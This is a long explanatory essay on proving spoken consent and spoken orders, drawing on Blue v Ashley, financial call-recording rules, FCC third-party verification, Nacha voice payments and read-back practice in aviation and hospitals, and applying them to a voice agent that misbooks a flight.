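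Leggatt had argued in an earlier case that judges in commercial trials should rely little, if at all, on witnesses' memories of conversations. He preferred to rely on documents and known or probable facts. He wrote that people tend to trust vivid memories and confident witnesses too much, even though people rewrite their memories each time they recall an event. Preparing for a trial makes this worse, because witnesses reread statements that lawyers have drafted for them. The English Court of Appeal warned in *Kogan v Martin* (2019) that his advice is not a general rule, and that judges must still weigh testimony alongside the documents.

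The evidence in Blue's case was almost entirely memories. Blue remembered a final figure of £15 million, two of the bankers remembered £10 million, the third thought it was £8 million, and Ashley didn't recall discussing a bonus at all. Leggatt accepted Blue's figure, partly because people remember information about themselves better. The arithmetic also supported it. One banker remembered suggesting that Ashley double the sum, and another remembered Ashley splitting the difference. If they started from £10 million, doubling it to £20 million and splitting the difference gives £15 million. To end at £10 million, they would have had to start from £6,666,666, an unlikely figure for anyone to suggest in a pub.

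Leggatt did not accept Blue's claim that Ashley had allowed three years to reach the target. Nobody else remembered a three-year limit, and Blue had left it out of both a timeline he prepared in January 2015 and a letter he gave Ashley that March. Leggatt concluded that Blue had probably reconstructed it later.

The judge believed Blue about the most important words, but Blue still lost. English courts ask how a reasonable person would have understood the words in context, and Leggatt was sure that such a person would not have taken them as a serious offer. Everyone was laughing. The evening was meant to win over the bankers, and nobody discussed what Blue would have to do for the money. His work was unlikely to double the share price of a large company, and £15 million was about sixty times what his firm would earn in a year if he worked full time. All three bankers, one of whom was not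 drinking, thought it was banter.

Blue's later conduct also counted against him. He wrote nothing down after the meeting, and even on his own account he did not raise the promise with Ashley for almost eleven months. When the price reached £8, his wife texted him that Ashley needed to confirm the deal by email, but Blue did not follow this up. He said Ashley had offered to put something in writing before paying the £1 million, and that he had declined. His resignation letter in December 2014 complained about his role but did not mention an unpaid bonus. Leggatt thought the £1 million was probably an advance linked to a plan to make Blue finance director.

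On the day the share price passed £8, Blue made one note, with the date, the price, the time and the word "Acknowledged". He took this to mean that Ashley had acknowledged the debt, but on Blue's own account Ashley had only agreed that he had seen the share price. An action log with the entry "user confirmed, 14:02:09" would have the same weakness unless it also included what the agent had asked the user to confirm. Blue secretly taped a later meeting, in March 2015, but Ashley said only that he would take the letter away and think about it.

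As the claimant, Blue had to prove that there was a contract and what its terms were. Leggatt held that the missing deadline would have defeated the claim even if Ashley had been serious. A court can sometimes fill such a gap by allowing a reasonable time, for instance to deliver goods, but in this case the court had no standard for deciding how long Blue should have had to double a share price.

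### Dana in court

Dana's dispute avoids the obstacles that defeated Sawyer. Changing a flight later the same week is well within the one-year rule, and a flight is a service, so the $500 rule for goods does not apply. The airline also offers something new in return for her money. A court would not need to treat her voice as a signature.

If a user told an agent to take out a two-year car lease, a bare "yeah, do it" would be risky evidence, even in her own voice. The agent could strengthen the evidence by telling her that it was recording, reading out the main terms and asking whether she wanted to sign the agreement by saying so. She would also need a copy she could keep. If the law required the leasing company to give her certain information in writing, the agent would have to show it on a screen or email it to her.

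*Blue v Ashley* is more useful for the flight itself. An English judge would ask what a reasonable person would have understood by Dana's sentence, given the background both sides knew. If her existing ticket was to Portland, Oregon, she was probably asking for an earlier departure. If it was to Chicago, her sentence would be much less clear. A meeting in her calendar might count as background only if the agent had access to the calendar, and courts have yet to settle whether software "knows" something it could have looked up but didn't.

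A recording could also reduce the weight of Dana's account of what she meant. Leggatt considered what the people in the pub had privately understood because, without a recording, he couldn't know their exact words or tone. With clear audio, a judge would have less need for such evidence from Dana or her passenger. How quickly she complained would still matter, as Blue's long silence did.

The burden of proof would depend on who was claiming what. If the company sued Dana for an unpaid $529, it would have to prove that she had agreed to that amount. But voice agents usually pay first, so Dana is more likely to be the one suing, and she may have to prove that her $400 limit included the change fee. Some statutes shift the burden. In Bradley's case, for example, the company had to prove that she had consented to its calls.

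Missing records would not necessarily help Dana either. Blue's lawyers asked Leggatt to infer from Sports Direct's refusal to search its files voluntarily that it was hiding something. He declined because nobody had shown that the company had a duty to hand over the documents. He accepted that a judge might draw such an inference if a party deliberately destroyed or concealed documents it was obliged to disclose. If the company behind Dana's agent had deleted her recording on its normal schedule, with no duty to keep it, she could not rely on a court to assume the recording would have proved her right.

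## Recorded telephone orders in financial markets

Many financial firms must by law record their customers' orders and keep the recordings, whereas the company behind Dana's agent may be free to delete her recording. A customer can commit a large sum in a dozen words over the phone to a broker, without signing anything. New York's exception for recorded currency trades and swaps does not help a trader whose firm recorded nothing.

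### Which calls firms must record

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees American trading in most swaps and in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. In 2010 Congress required swap dealers to keep records of their phone calls. The CFTC's *Adaptation of Regulations To Incorporate Swaps* (2012) put a similar duty on firms that handle customers' orders, including brokers that hold customers' money and floor brokers when they trade for someone else. Introducing brokers, which pass on orders without holding the money, are covered only if they earned more than $5 million from this work over three years. That left about 75 of more than 1,400 introducing brokers subject to the rule. Exempt brokers must still write down each order.

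These firms must record phone conversations about quotes, bids, offers, instructions, trading or prices if the conversation leads to a trade. The rule covers voicemail and mobile phones but not face-to-face conversations. The Minneapolis Grain Exchange objected that nobody knows at the start of a call whether it will lead to a trade, so a firm would have to record every call. The Futures Industry Association, which represents brokers, made the same point about customers who call about something else and then decide to place an order. They were probably right about the practical effect, because a firm can't go back and record a call that turns out to have led to a trade.

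The test also leaves a gap when no trade follows a call. If a customer says she ordered a sale and the broker ignored her, the broker may have had no duty to record the call. The broker must keep a written record of unfilled and cancelled orders, but it writes that record itself, and it may have written nothing if it misheard the customer or forgot the order.

Article 16(7) of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, requires firms to record calls that are intended to lead to a trade, even if none follows. Firms must tell clients in advance that they record calls, and may not take phone orders from a client they haven't told. They must also take reasonable steps to stop employees making or taking such calls on private devices that the firm can't record.

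If a client gives an order in person, the firm can make written notes instead of a recording. Article 76 of the regulation that fills in the details of MiFID II lists what the notes must include: the date, time and place, who attended, who asked for the meeting, and the price, volume, type and timing of the order. This list is a reasonable minimum for any record of a spoken order, and an auditor could check a voice agent's log against it.

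### How long they keep them

The CFTC first proposed that firms keep recordings for five years, the usual period for other records. A group of cotton cooperatives called this burdensome, and CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchanges, suggested six months. One member of the public, Chris Barnard, wanted firms to keep everything indefinitely. The CFTC settled on one year, which it considered long enough for its investigations. Regulation 1.31, as it appeared in June 2026 in the eCFR's *Regulatory records; retention and production*, still requires firms to keep the recordings for at least one year and most other records for at least five.

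MiFID II requires firms to keep recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and to give clients copies of their own calls on request. Regulation 1.31 gives the CFTC and the Justice Department access to the records but does not mention customers, so an American customer with a complaint may need the firm's goodwill or a court order to get a copy. For someone in Dana's position, the right to a copy could matter more than the extra years of retention.

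### What the recordings are for

According to the preamble to MiFID II, one purpose of recording telephone orders is to prove their terms. A recording lets the firm and client compare what the client asked for with what the firm did. The other main purpose is to detect market abuse, such as price manipulation.

The CFTC had similar aims. It expected recording to discourage brokers from misleading customers, and to help settle disputes that would otherwise depend on people's inconsistent memories, the kind of evidence that Leggatt distrusted in *Blue v Ashley*. A recording that shows when a customer placed a large order also makes it easier to prove that the broker bought for himself before the order could push up the price.

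The CFTC cited several cases in which recorded calls had served as evidence of market abuse. In one, about manipulating the price of electricity futures, a judge admitted a floor broker's calls with a customer. These cases show that recordings can be valuable, but firms had made the recordings before the 2012 rule existed, so the cases are weak evidence of how much compulsory recording adds. About 80 per cent of large British financial firms were also recording their traders' calls before their regulator required it, presumably because they thought it worth the money. The Commodity Markets Council, a trade group, replied that this was irrelevant to American farm businesses trading for themselves.

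### What recording costs

The best cost figures come from *Regulator Assessment* (2018), in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, estimated the effect of going further than MiFID II required. The largest cost fell on about 448 investment managers who traded for clients at their own discretion and did not yet record their calls.

The FCA estimated that recording calls would cost firms £391 to £441 per recorded person in the first year and £371 to £421 in later years. Storing a year of calls accounted for only £6 of this. The storage estimate included a backup and assumed that each line was in use for 70 per cent of an eight-hour day, which produces about 10.4 gigabytes a year. Extending retention from six months to five years would eventually add four and a half years of recordings, at a cost of £27 per person per year, which is still far less than the cost of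 phone lines, equipment and maintenance.

The total cost across the 448 firms was between £2.5 million and £5 million in the first year and slightly less in each year after that. There is much less evidence of the benefits. The FCA thought that the benefits to consumers and society, such as faster settlement of disputes, would probably exceed the costs, but it gave no figure because the law on these assessments excluded such benefits. It did report that while these managers were exempt, investigators had to collect recordings from several brokers to reconstruct what a single manager had done.

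American estimates varied much more. A vendor of recording services told the CFTC that recording would cost about $50 a month for a landline and $90 for a mobile, plus $13 to store the calls from either. At those prices, a firm with five of each would pay roughly $10,000 a year. The Futures Industry Association reported that some of its members had spent $300,000 to $600,000 on recording landlines alone, and estimated that recording mobiles would cost up to $2.5 million, depending on the firm's size. The vendor had a reason to give low figures and the association high ones, but they were also describing different things, since large firms often run their own systems.

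The CFTC responded by exempting small introducing brokers and many firms that trade only for themselves, and gave the rest about a year to comply. The Commodity Markets Council's *CMC Rule 1.35 Interpretive Guidance Request Letter* (2013) still objected that the real costs of keeping written and spoken records were "exponentially higher" than the official estimates. In 2015 the CFTC's *Records of Commodity Interest and Related Cash or Forward Transactions* also exempted commodity trading advisers, who mostly trade at their own discretion and so take few orders by phone.

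All these figures are old and mostly cover the cost of adding recorders to phone systems. A voice agent already receives speech as digital audio, so the company behind it would mainly pay for storage and security. Storage appears to be cheap, judging by the British figures.

### Privacy

Falmouth Farm Supply told the CFTC that recording farmers' calls with a grain business would invade the farmers' privacy. The CFTC dropped its plan to require recording of calls that lead only to ordinary purchases of grain and other goods. It suggested that firms protect employees' privacy by excluding certain numbers from recording or by banning personal calls on recorded lines.

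Some critics also argued that recording would be illegal in some states. Federal law lets one party to a call record it, but states such as California require everyone's consent. The CFTC answered that a firm can announce the recording, and that anyone who then stays on the line has consented. This works well for a call between two people, but less well in Dana's car, where a passenger might get in after the announcement and not know that the agent is recording. European firms must also follow data protection law, which limits how long they can keep personal information.

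### Business on unrecorded channels

The National Introducing Brokers Association predicted that brokers who did not want to record their calls would find a way around the rule. Several firms and trade groups asked the CFTC to apply the rule only to employer-provided phones. The CFTC refused because anyone could then avoid being recorded by using a personal phone. Firms must keep business covered by the rule off phones they can't record, though the CFTC said it would treat a good-faith effort to comply as a mitigating factor.

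Later events proved the association partly right, although the largest cases involved written messages rather than calls. In December 2021 JPMorgan was fined $200 million for failing to monitor employees' use of WhatsApp and iMessage, according to Finance Magnates. Sixteen Wall Street firms paid a total of $1.1 billion in 2022. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates trading in shares and bonds, says it brought 95 such cases from the 2022 fiscal year onwards, with penalties of $2.3 billion (quoted in Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025*).

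The SEC's current leaders think this was a mistake. Their April 2026 statement, quoted in *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), complained that the agency had "misapplied" its resources "to pursue media headlines". AltsWire's *SEC filed 22 fewer enforcement actions in 2025* reports that they also argue the cases identified no direct harm to investors. This argument has a weakness, because the missing messages could have contained evidence of harm. However, a firm can lose many trivial messages, and a fine based on the number of missing records would not distinguish these from hidden orders.

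The change in policy has limits. The SEC refused to give firms that had already settled the better terms it later gave others, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has not made the same change, according to Sullivan's *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (2026). The duty to keep records may itself change, since Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* lists the rules for brokers among those the SEC might revise. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* presents an opposing view, crediting the penalties with making firms take recordkeeping more seriously.

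Voice agents have a similar weakness even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Dana might ask for a flight aloud and then type "Oregon, not Maine" in the company's app. An auditor who had only the audio would miss the typed part of the instruction. The records need to be complete, meaning that they include every relevant event, so someone has to know all the channels through which a user can reach the agent.

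### Transcripts and AI summaries

Firms must keep recorded calls for one year and most other records for five. According to *When Good Intentions Go Awry* (Martin, 2019), some firms feared that transcribing a call creates a new electronic record, which they would have to keep for the longer period. Martin was an executive at Fonetic, a company with products for analysing calls, so he had a commercial interest in the question.

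Regulation 1.31 sets a minimum retention period of one year for records "of oral communications" but does not mention transcripts or AI summaries. A firm could argue that a transcript is one of these records. A regulator could reply that it is a separate written record, particularly if an employee or software relied on it to place an order.

If the longer period applies, a firm could lawfully delete the audio after a year and keep the transcript for another four. Nobody could then check whether the customer said "sell fifty" or the software misheard "fifteen". An AI summary would be riskier, because the model also filters out details as unimportant. A firm that acts on a transcript or summary would do better to keep the audio for as long as the text. MiFID II largely avoids the mismatch by setting the same period for calls and electronic messages.

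### Finding the call behind a trade

Suppose a customer tells her broker, "Same again, but double it." The recording proves that she said this, but not which contract she meant or how many she already had. The trade record lists the broker's purchase of 100 corn contracts at 10:42, with no note of who asked for it. An auditor has to compare the two to check whether the broker followed the order. Matching the times may be enough on a quiet day, but not if the customer made several trades within a few minutes or the two clocks disagree.

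The CFTC originally wanted firms to keep a separate file for each trade, labelled with the transaction and the other party. Barclays replied that no technology could do this automatically, and that its staff would have to label more than 2.4 billion electronic messages a year by hand. It added that one call might cover several trades. CME Group pointed out that the conversations leading to a single trade might be spread over several days. The CFTC dropped the separate files in 2012 but still required firms to be able to search their records by transaction.

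In 2015 the CFTC relaxed the rule again. Firms no longer have to link a conversation to a particular trade, as long as they can find and retrieve any record promptly, accurately and reliably. Voitrax, which stood to lose business because it was developing software to make the links, told the CFTC that searching becomes unworkable when there are too many recordings. The CFTC's earlier estimates gave this argument some support. It had calculated that one request could take between 50 and 5,000 hours and cost $7,800 to $780,000 if a firm had to find the right calls by listening to them. The Futures Industry Association had warned that software for spotting key words might find fewer than half of the relevant conversations.

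Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so searching should now take much less work. But even with a better search engine, an investigator still can't find out what "same again" referred to if nobody stored the connection.

Orders that pass through several parties need a record at each step. If a customer phones an introducing broker, who then phones a larger firm, the larger firm's recording contains only what the broker said. The CFTC therefore requires an introducing broker covered by the rule to record the customer's call as well. Like the larger firm, the airline in Dana's case has a record only of the request it received, for a flight to PWM, and that record can't show whether Dana asked for Maine.

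Brokers found it difficult to link recorded calls to trades because people talked on one system and traded on another. A voice agent's software can both receive the speech and send the tool call, so it can give them the same reference number when it commits to the action. If Dana set her $400 limit in one conversation and chose the flight in another, the log entry for the booking should point to both recordings.

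It also matters when someone made the link. The CFTC's *Recordkeeping* (2017) stopped requiring firms to store electronic records in a form that can't be overwritten, but it still requires them to keep corrections and data showing how and when each record was created or changed. With similar data, an auditor could tell whether the agent linked Dana's words to the booking at the time or an employee linked them after she complained.

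## Spoken consent to phone-company switches and bank debits

Recordings of trading calls mostly help settle disagreements about an order that the customer meant to place. They help less when a seller has tricked someone into saying yes or has made up the order. Some American phone companies did both in the 1990s, and regulators responded with detailed rules on how to obtain and prove spoken consent.

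### The verifier's questions

After the break-up of AT&T in the 1980s, Americans could choose a long-distance company separately from their local one. A long-distance company could gain a customer by sending a change request to the local company, and some sent requests that customers had never agreed to, a practice called slamming. Slamming complaints to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, rose from 8,761 in 1995 to 20,475 in 1997, according to the FCC's *Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2025).

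Congress banned slamming in 1996, and the FCC lets phone companies prove consent in several ways. A company can get a signature, for instance, or have the customer call an automated line from the number they want to switch. It can also use third-party verification, in which someone independent of the seller confirms the sale by phone. The FCC's *Verification of orders for telecommunications service* (2021) sets out the procedure.

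The phone company and its marketing agents may not own, manage, control or direct the verifier. The verifier must also work in a separate place and have no financial incentive to confirm sales. After making the sale, the salesperson can set up a three-way call but must leave the line as soon as the customer and the verifier are connected. The verifier then has to establish:

- the date, and the customer's identity, using a detail such as a date of birth or social security number
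- that the person on the phone is entitled to change the phone company
- that they want to change it
- that they understand this is a change of company and not, say, an upgrade or a way of combining bills
- the name of the new company, and the phone numbers and types of service involved.

The verifier must speak the language used in the sale and may not promote the company's services. If the customer has another question for the salesperson, the verifier must explain that completing the verification will authorise the switch. According to an FCC notice, if the salesperson comes back to answer, a new verification must follow. The recording must include everything the customer says and hears during the verification, and the phone company must keep it for at least two years. Software can ask the questions instead of a person if it meets the same conditions and customers can ask for a human at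 any time.

The question about upgrades is probably the most useful for voice agents, because it describes the mistake the customer is most likely making. Dana's agent could have asked whether she understood that she was changing her destination, not just taking an earlier flight to the same city. The question about entitlement is weaker because the customer only has to say yes, and a spouse who isn't entitled to change the account may well know the date of birth.

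### Coached answers and the 2018 changes

A salesperson can prepare the customer before the verifier joins the call, for example by saying that the next few questions are a formality and that the answer to each is yes. The recorded verification would then sound valid. In one case, a telemarketer for Clear Rate Communications falsely told a customer that her phone company, Verizon, had gone out of business. Someone who believed this could honestly tell a verifier that she wanted to switch.

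In 2018 the FCC therefore extended its rule to the sales call. It banned material misrepresentations, and if a customer credibly alleges one, the phone company must produce persuasive evidence to rebut the claim. If the company did mislead the customer, the consent is invalid. The FCC confirmed in 2024 that this holds even when the recording of the verification appears valid. A company that recorded only the verification may therefore have little evidence to defend itself.

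The penalties also became heavier. A company that the FCC fines for breaking the verification rules may not use third-party verification for five years. If a customer has paid a company that slammed them, that company must pay 150 per cent of the amount to the customer's chosen company, which refunds half of what the customer paid. This remedy punishes the slammer more than it compensates the customer.

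In 2018, the FCC relaxed its requirement that verifiers get separate consent for each service in a sale, such as local and long-distance calls. The Benton Institute's *FCC Bans Misrepresentation in Sales Calls & Unauthorized Charges* reports that the FCC found this time-consuming and potentially confusing for customers. A voice agent that asked Dana to approve every step of a booking could have the same problem, because she might start saying yes without listening.

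Verifiers can also ask the wrong question. Fifteen customers complained that U.S. Telecom Long Distance had switched them without permission, and the company responded with recordings of their verifications. FCC staff still ruled against the company, pointing out that changing companies "differs from merely making changes" to a customer's service. The verifier had apparently obtained clear answers to a question about changing the customers' service rather than their phone company.

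It is hard to tell how well verification worked overall. The FCC issued more than 1,500 slamming orders in 2003 and had issued none in 2025 by July, but by then few people bought long-distance service separately, so there were far fewer customers to slam. Most of the recent complaints concerned internet or mobile phone services, which the verification rules don't cover. They involved just two companies, one of which the FCC had fined for slamming in 2015 under an earlier name. This is slight evidence that the rules restrained such companies where they applied.

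### Debits by phone and smart speaker

Nacha writes the rules for ACH, the network that American banks use for direct debits and many other transfers. Its rules on spoken consent used to cover only phone calls. Nacha's *Meaningful Modernization* describes changes that took effect in September 2021 and extended these rules to other ways of talking to a company, including through Alexa and Siri.

The changes also introduced the "standing authorisation", in which a customer agrees in advance to payments they will trigger later, for instance by telling a smart speaker to pay a bill. Recurring debits, by contrast, go out at regular intervals without further action by the customer.

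| Spoken consent to | What the company needs | How long it must keep this |
|---|---|---|
| A single debit | A recording, or a written notice to the customer before the payment settles | Two years from the authorisation |
| Recurring debits | A recording, and evidence that it sent the customer a copy of the authorisation | Two years after the authorisation ends |
| A standing authorisation | A recording, or a written notice before the first payment settles | Two years after the authorisation ends |

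The stricter terms for recurring debits come partly from Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, which requires the company to send the copy. This seems sensible because one misunderstanding could cost the customer money every month.

For a single debit, the company can choose between keeping a recording and sending a notice. A recording helps to settle a dispute afterwards, while a notice can prevent one, because a customer who reads that the company is about to take $529 can object before it does. But the notice contains only the company's interpretation of what the customer said. If the customer doesn't read it and there is no recording, nobody can check that interpretation later. The notice also only has to arrive before the payment settles, so the customer may not have much time to object. For a voice agent, doing both would be better than doing either alone.

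A company with a standing authorisation may have no record of the instructions a customer gives under it. Suppose Dana agrees in March to pay her electricity bills through a smart speaker, and the company records her agreement. In June she says "pay my bill", and the company takes two months' money when she meant one. Nacha lets the company rely on the March authorisation, so it doesn't have to meet the authorisation requirements for phone or internet payments again in June. The company may therefore have strong evidence of the March agreement, which nobody disputes, but no recording of the June instruction that led to the dispute.

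The company must still meet the security requirements for each channel. For example, it has to encrypt bank details that customers give over the internet and validate an account number before first using it in an internet payment. Validation can show that an account is genuine, but not that the person talking to the speaker is allowed to spend from it.

If a customer denies having authorised a debit, their bank can ask the company's bank for proof, which may be an audio file. The company's bank then has ten banking days to provide the proof or agree to the payment's return. The customer does not have to find the recording, which puts them in a much better position than Dana if she has to sue. But returning the money may be cheaper for the company than searching its files, so a small dispute can end without anyone finding out what the customer said. The customer's bank can still insist on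 seeing the proof, for instance if there is a lawsuit.

### A "yes" out of context

A recorded "yes" is poor evidence without the question it answered. A dishonest seller could cut the word out of one conversation and paste it into another. A company that saved only the last few seconds of each call could lose the question by accident. The passenger's "yeah, do it" in Dana's car would, on its own, sound like consent to almost anything.

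The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, addressed this problem when it updated its rules for sales calls. Under its *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024), a complete record of consent includes the customer's name and phone number, the date, the purpose of the consent, a copy of the consent, and a copy of the request "in the same manner and format in which it was presented". Blue's one-word note, "Acknowledged", would not meet this standard. Recording the purpose matters because a company may later rely on consent for more than it told the customer about, as happened to Bradley.

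For payment methods that lack the legal protections of a credit card, telemarketers need the customer's "express verifiable authorisation". They can prove it with a signature, a recording or, in many cases, a written confirmation sent after the sale. In 2003 the FTC stopped accepting written confirmations for free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. Customers who think they agreed to something free are presumably less likely to read a letter about paying for it.

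The 2024 amendments also increased the retention period from two years to five and required telemarketers to log most calls to the nearest second, in Coordinated Universal Time. The FTC had had trouble matching what telemarketers said to the phone companies' records of their calls, and some of those records were gone by the time investigators traced the caller. A voice agent that takes instructions through an app may fall outside a rule about sales calls, but the list is a good model for its records.

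Nacha's two-year retention period can preserve proof of consent for longer than the FTC's five-year period, because the two start at different times. The FTC's begins when the company creates the record. If a customer gave permission in 2026 and an agent was still relying on it in 2032, the company could already have deleted the proof. Nacha's period for recurring debits and standing authorisations begins only when the authorisation ends, which suits an agent that follows a spending limit its user set years earlier.

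Keeping the whole conversation makes it harder to take a "yes" out of context, but it is no defence against cloned voices. Wein and Crotty (2025) warn of "manufactured consent" in *Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges*, their comments to the FCC on behalf of consumer groups. A dishonest phone company could clone a customer's voice and fake an entire verification, with every question in the right order. The FCC's rule offers limited protection because the phone company is responsible for keeping the recording. It would be safer if the verifier kept a copy too.

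### When the seller owns the voice agent

A company that sells through its own voice agent would fail the FCC's independence test if the agent also verified the sale. Nacha's *Voice Payments* (2022) describes a similar arrangement for paying bills. The customer speaks to the biller's own voice app, and the biller creates the debit, credits the customer's account and must keep the proof of authorisation. Nobody outside the biller needs to check the customer's instruction before the money moves.

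The company could have a second AI model ask the questions. This might catch some errors, but both models could make the same mistake about Portland. Because the company would also own the second model, using it would do little to rebut a customer's claim that the company had designed the whole conversation to get a yes.

An outside verification service could do better. It would receive the proposed booking, question Dana without the agent taking part, and keep its own recording. The delay might be acceptable for a car lease, but not for a cup of coffee. The seller would presumably choose and pay the service, which might then approve bad sales to keep the contract, so there would still need to be a penalty for doing so.

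The customer's bank, which already has a role in the payment, is another candidate. In the other arrangement Nacha's guide describes, the customer uses their bank's voice app and the bank sends money to the biller. A bank may earn something from the payment but has little stake in what the customer buys. It could have shown Dana the $529 on her phone and asked her to approve it, which would have exposed the disagreement about her $400 limit. It probably couldn't have caught the wrong Portland, because a payment to an airline would look the same for either city.

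A neutral verifier should gain nothing whether the customer says yes or no. The airline knows the destination, but it profits from the booking. The FCC's rule forbids the company that carries out a switch from verifying the customer's consent, presumably because that company might be a rival with a reason to obstruct the change.

The FCC has since proposed to do without verifiers. Under its July 2025 plan, which it does not appear to have adopted, phone companies could design their own procedures for verifying consent. In a dispute, a company would have to prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that it had followed those procedures and had not misled the customer. The plan would be easy to apply to voice agents because it doesn't depend on a particular technology. But a company could follow its own procedure and still misunderstand the customer, and it would have an incentive to choose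 a procedure that was easy to satisfy. The plan would limit that choice only by requiring the procedure to be "reasonably designed".

Wein and Crotty accept much of the plan but want it to require "prior express consent", so that a company can't argue that customers agreed to a switch by paying the bill. They would also presume that a company had complied if it used one of the existing methods, unless the customer could show otherwise. If lawmakers took the same approach to voice agents, a seller could still verify consent itself, but paying for an independent check would strengthen its position in a dispute.

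## Read-back in aviation and hospitals

The phone companies' verifiers could take a few minutes because switching long-distance companies was not urgent. Pilots and nurses often act on spoken orders immediately, which leaves no time for an independent verifier, so the two people in the conversation check each other. They do this mainly through read-back, in which the listener repeats the instruction so that the speaker can catch errors.

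### How controllers check pilots

An air traffic controller might tell a pilot to turn to a heading of 210. The pilot repeats the heading and gives the aircraft's call sign, usually an airline name and flight number. The controller listens and corrects any mistake. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) explains why a missed mistake is dangerous. If the pilot answers "one two zero" and the controller doesn't notice, nobody knows whether the pilot misspoke and will fly the right heading or misheard and will fly the wrong one.

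Cardosi (1994) measured how often this happens in a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, which regulates American aviation. A former controller and two pilots analysed 48 hours of tape from ten airport towers. Pilots repeated all or part of 65 per cent of the 8,444 substantive messages, and answered most of the others with a "roger" or a click of the microphone. Only 19 read-backs, well under 1 per cent, contained an error. Controllers noticed 12 of the 19, or 63 per cent.

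*The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) reported results that look far worse. It covered about 52 hours of recordings from five busy facilities that handle aircraft approaching and leaving airports. About 6 per cent of read-backs were faulty, and controllers corrected only 58 of the 723 errors, or 8 per cent.

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Prinzo and her co-authors counted missing words as errors, and these made up nearly two thirds of the total. If a controller said "reduce speed to two one zero knots" and the pilot replied "two ten knots", the missing words could count as an error. With looser scoring, the error rate fell to 1.3 per cent. Controllers corrected 8 of the 461 omissions but 38 of the 128 wrong numbers.

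That is still only 30 per cent of the wrong numbers. A second study, *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), covered aircraft between airports and found wrong or transposed details in 4 per cent of 3,799 read-backs. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix suggest that controllers may save their corrections for errors that could affect safety or the flow of traffic. This is plausible, because controllers can also watch the aircraft on radar, but a listener can't tell from the audio whether a controller let a harmless error pass or missed it.

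Other estimates of how many read-back errors controllers catch vary just as widely. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) cites research in which controllers handling aircraft between airports detected up to 90 per cent of the errors. Jameel and Helmke (2023), in *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*, say that controllers miss 40 to 60 per cent.

Missed errors rarely cause accidents. Chen and colleagues estimated that they contributed to 129 runway incursions, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission, over six years in the United States. That is about one incursion for every 163,000 missed errors. Some of the pilots who made these errors had only misspoken, and in other cases the mistake was harmless or somebody noticed it in time. When a voice agent makes a purchase, there may be no later chance to catch a mistake. If the agent sends the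 airline the code PWM, the airline books a flight to Portland, Maine, whichever Portland the user meant.

### What read-back can't catch

Suppose that listeners mishear 2 per cent of instructions and that read-back catches two thirds of these errors. Out of 1,000 instructions, they mishear 20, and the speakers correct about 13. Nearly 7 errors remain:

2% × (1 − ⅔) ≈ 0.67%.

The two-thirds catch rate is close to Cardosi's result, but the number of errors left depends heavily on that rate. If speakers caught 30 per cent of the errors, 14 would remain, and if they caught 90 per cent, 2 would.

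The calculation also leaves out misunderstandings in which both people use the same words. If Dana's agent had read back "your Thursday flight to Portland, the early one, under four hundred", she would have said yes, because it had repeated her perfectly. Suppose another 1 per cent of instructions contain a word that the speaker and listener understand differently. Repeating the word catches none of these errors, so the share of instructions with an uncaught error rises from 0.67 to 1.67 per cent.

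In one exchange on Cardosi's tapes, a controller told one airline's flight 1471 to change radio frequency when he meant another airline's. The pilot answered, "1471, good day", which would have been right for either flight. No harm followed, because the controller recognised the pilot's voice and no other flight 1471 was on the frequency.

Expectations make such errors harder to notice. Another controller said, "change runway, one six left, cleared to land", and the pilot, who expected the parallel runway, read back "one six right". Controllers also tend to hear what they expect. Dana, who was thinking of Oregon, could easily hear "Portland" as confirmation that the agent had understood her.

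A better read-back adds information. Prinzo and her co-authors point out that "three five zero" could be a heading, an altitude or a speed until the controller adds a word such as "knots". They also recommend that controllers repeat the names of places on a route and spell them out if necessary. A voice agent could similarly say "Portland, Maine" and "$529 in total". It should take these details from the request it is about to send, because the transcript contains only "Portland". Ordinary software can look up the city for the airport code PWM in the airline's list of airports, so the agent doesn't have to rely on a language model for it.

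An accurate read-back can also come from the wrong person. In one of Cardosi's cases, a controller cleared an airline's flight to land, and another flight of the same airline accepted the clearance. The flight numbers, 218 and 1018, ended in the same two digits, and both planes were approaching the same runway. They landed safely. In 81 cases, pilots answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and pilots or controllers corrected fewer than half of these discrepancies. If Dana's agent had read out the city and the price and her passenger had said "yeah, do it", the agent would have read back the right details but still lacked Dana's authorisation.

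### Verbal orders in hospitals

The American Medical Association's *Are verbal orders prohibited* defines a verbal order as a spoken order from a doctor or other licensed practitioner to someone authorised to receive and record it. Federal rules don't ban these orders, though some doctors and hospitals believe they do. A nurse who takes a verbal order writes it down and reads it back, and the doctor confirms or corrects it. A doctor later authenticates the written entry, typically by signing it.

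Writing an order down and reading it back from the page can catch errors that repeating it from memory would miss. If the nurse hears "fifteen" but writes "fifty", the doctor hears "fifty" read back and can correct it. A nurse who repeated the order from memory before writing it down could say "fifteen" correctly and still leave "fifty" in the record for the next shift. For the same reason, a voice agent should read out the details of its stored request.

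Authentication mainly helps establish who is responsible for an order. American hospitals in Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, once had to get verbal orders authenticated within 48 hours. According to the Federal Register (2012), the government dropped this deadline and left the timing to state law. Every order must still be dated and timed, and authenticated by the practitioner who gave it or another responsible for the patient.

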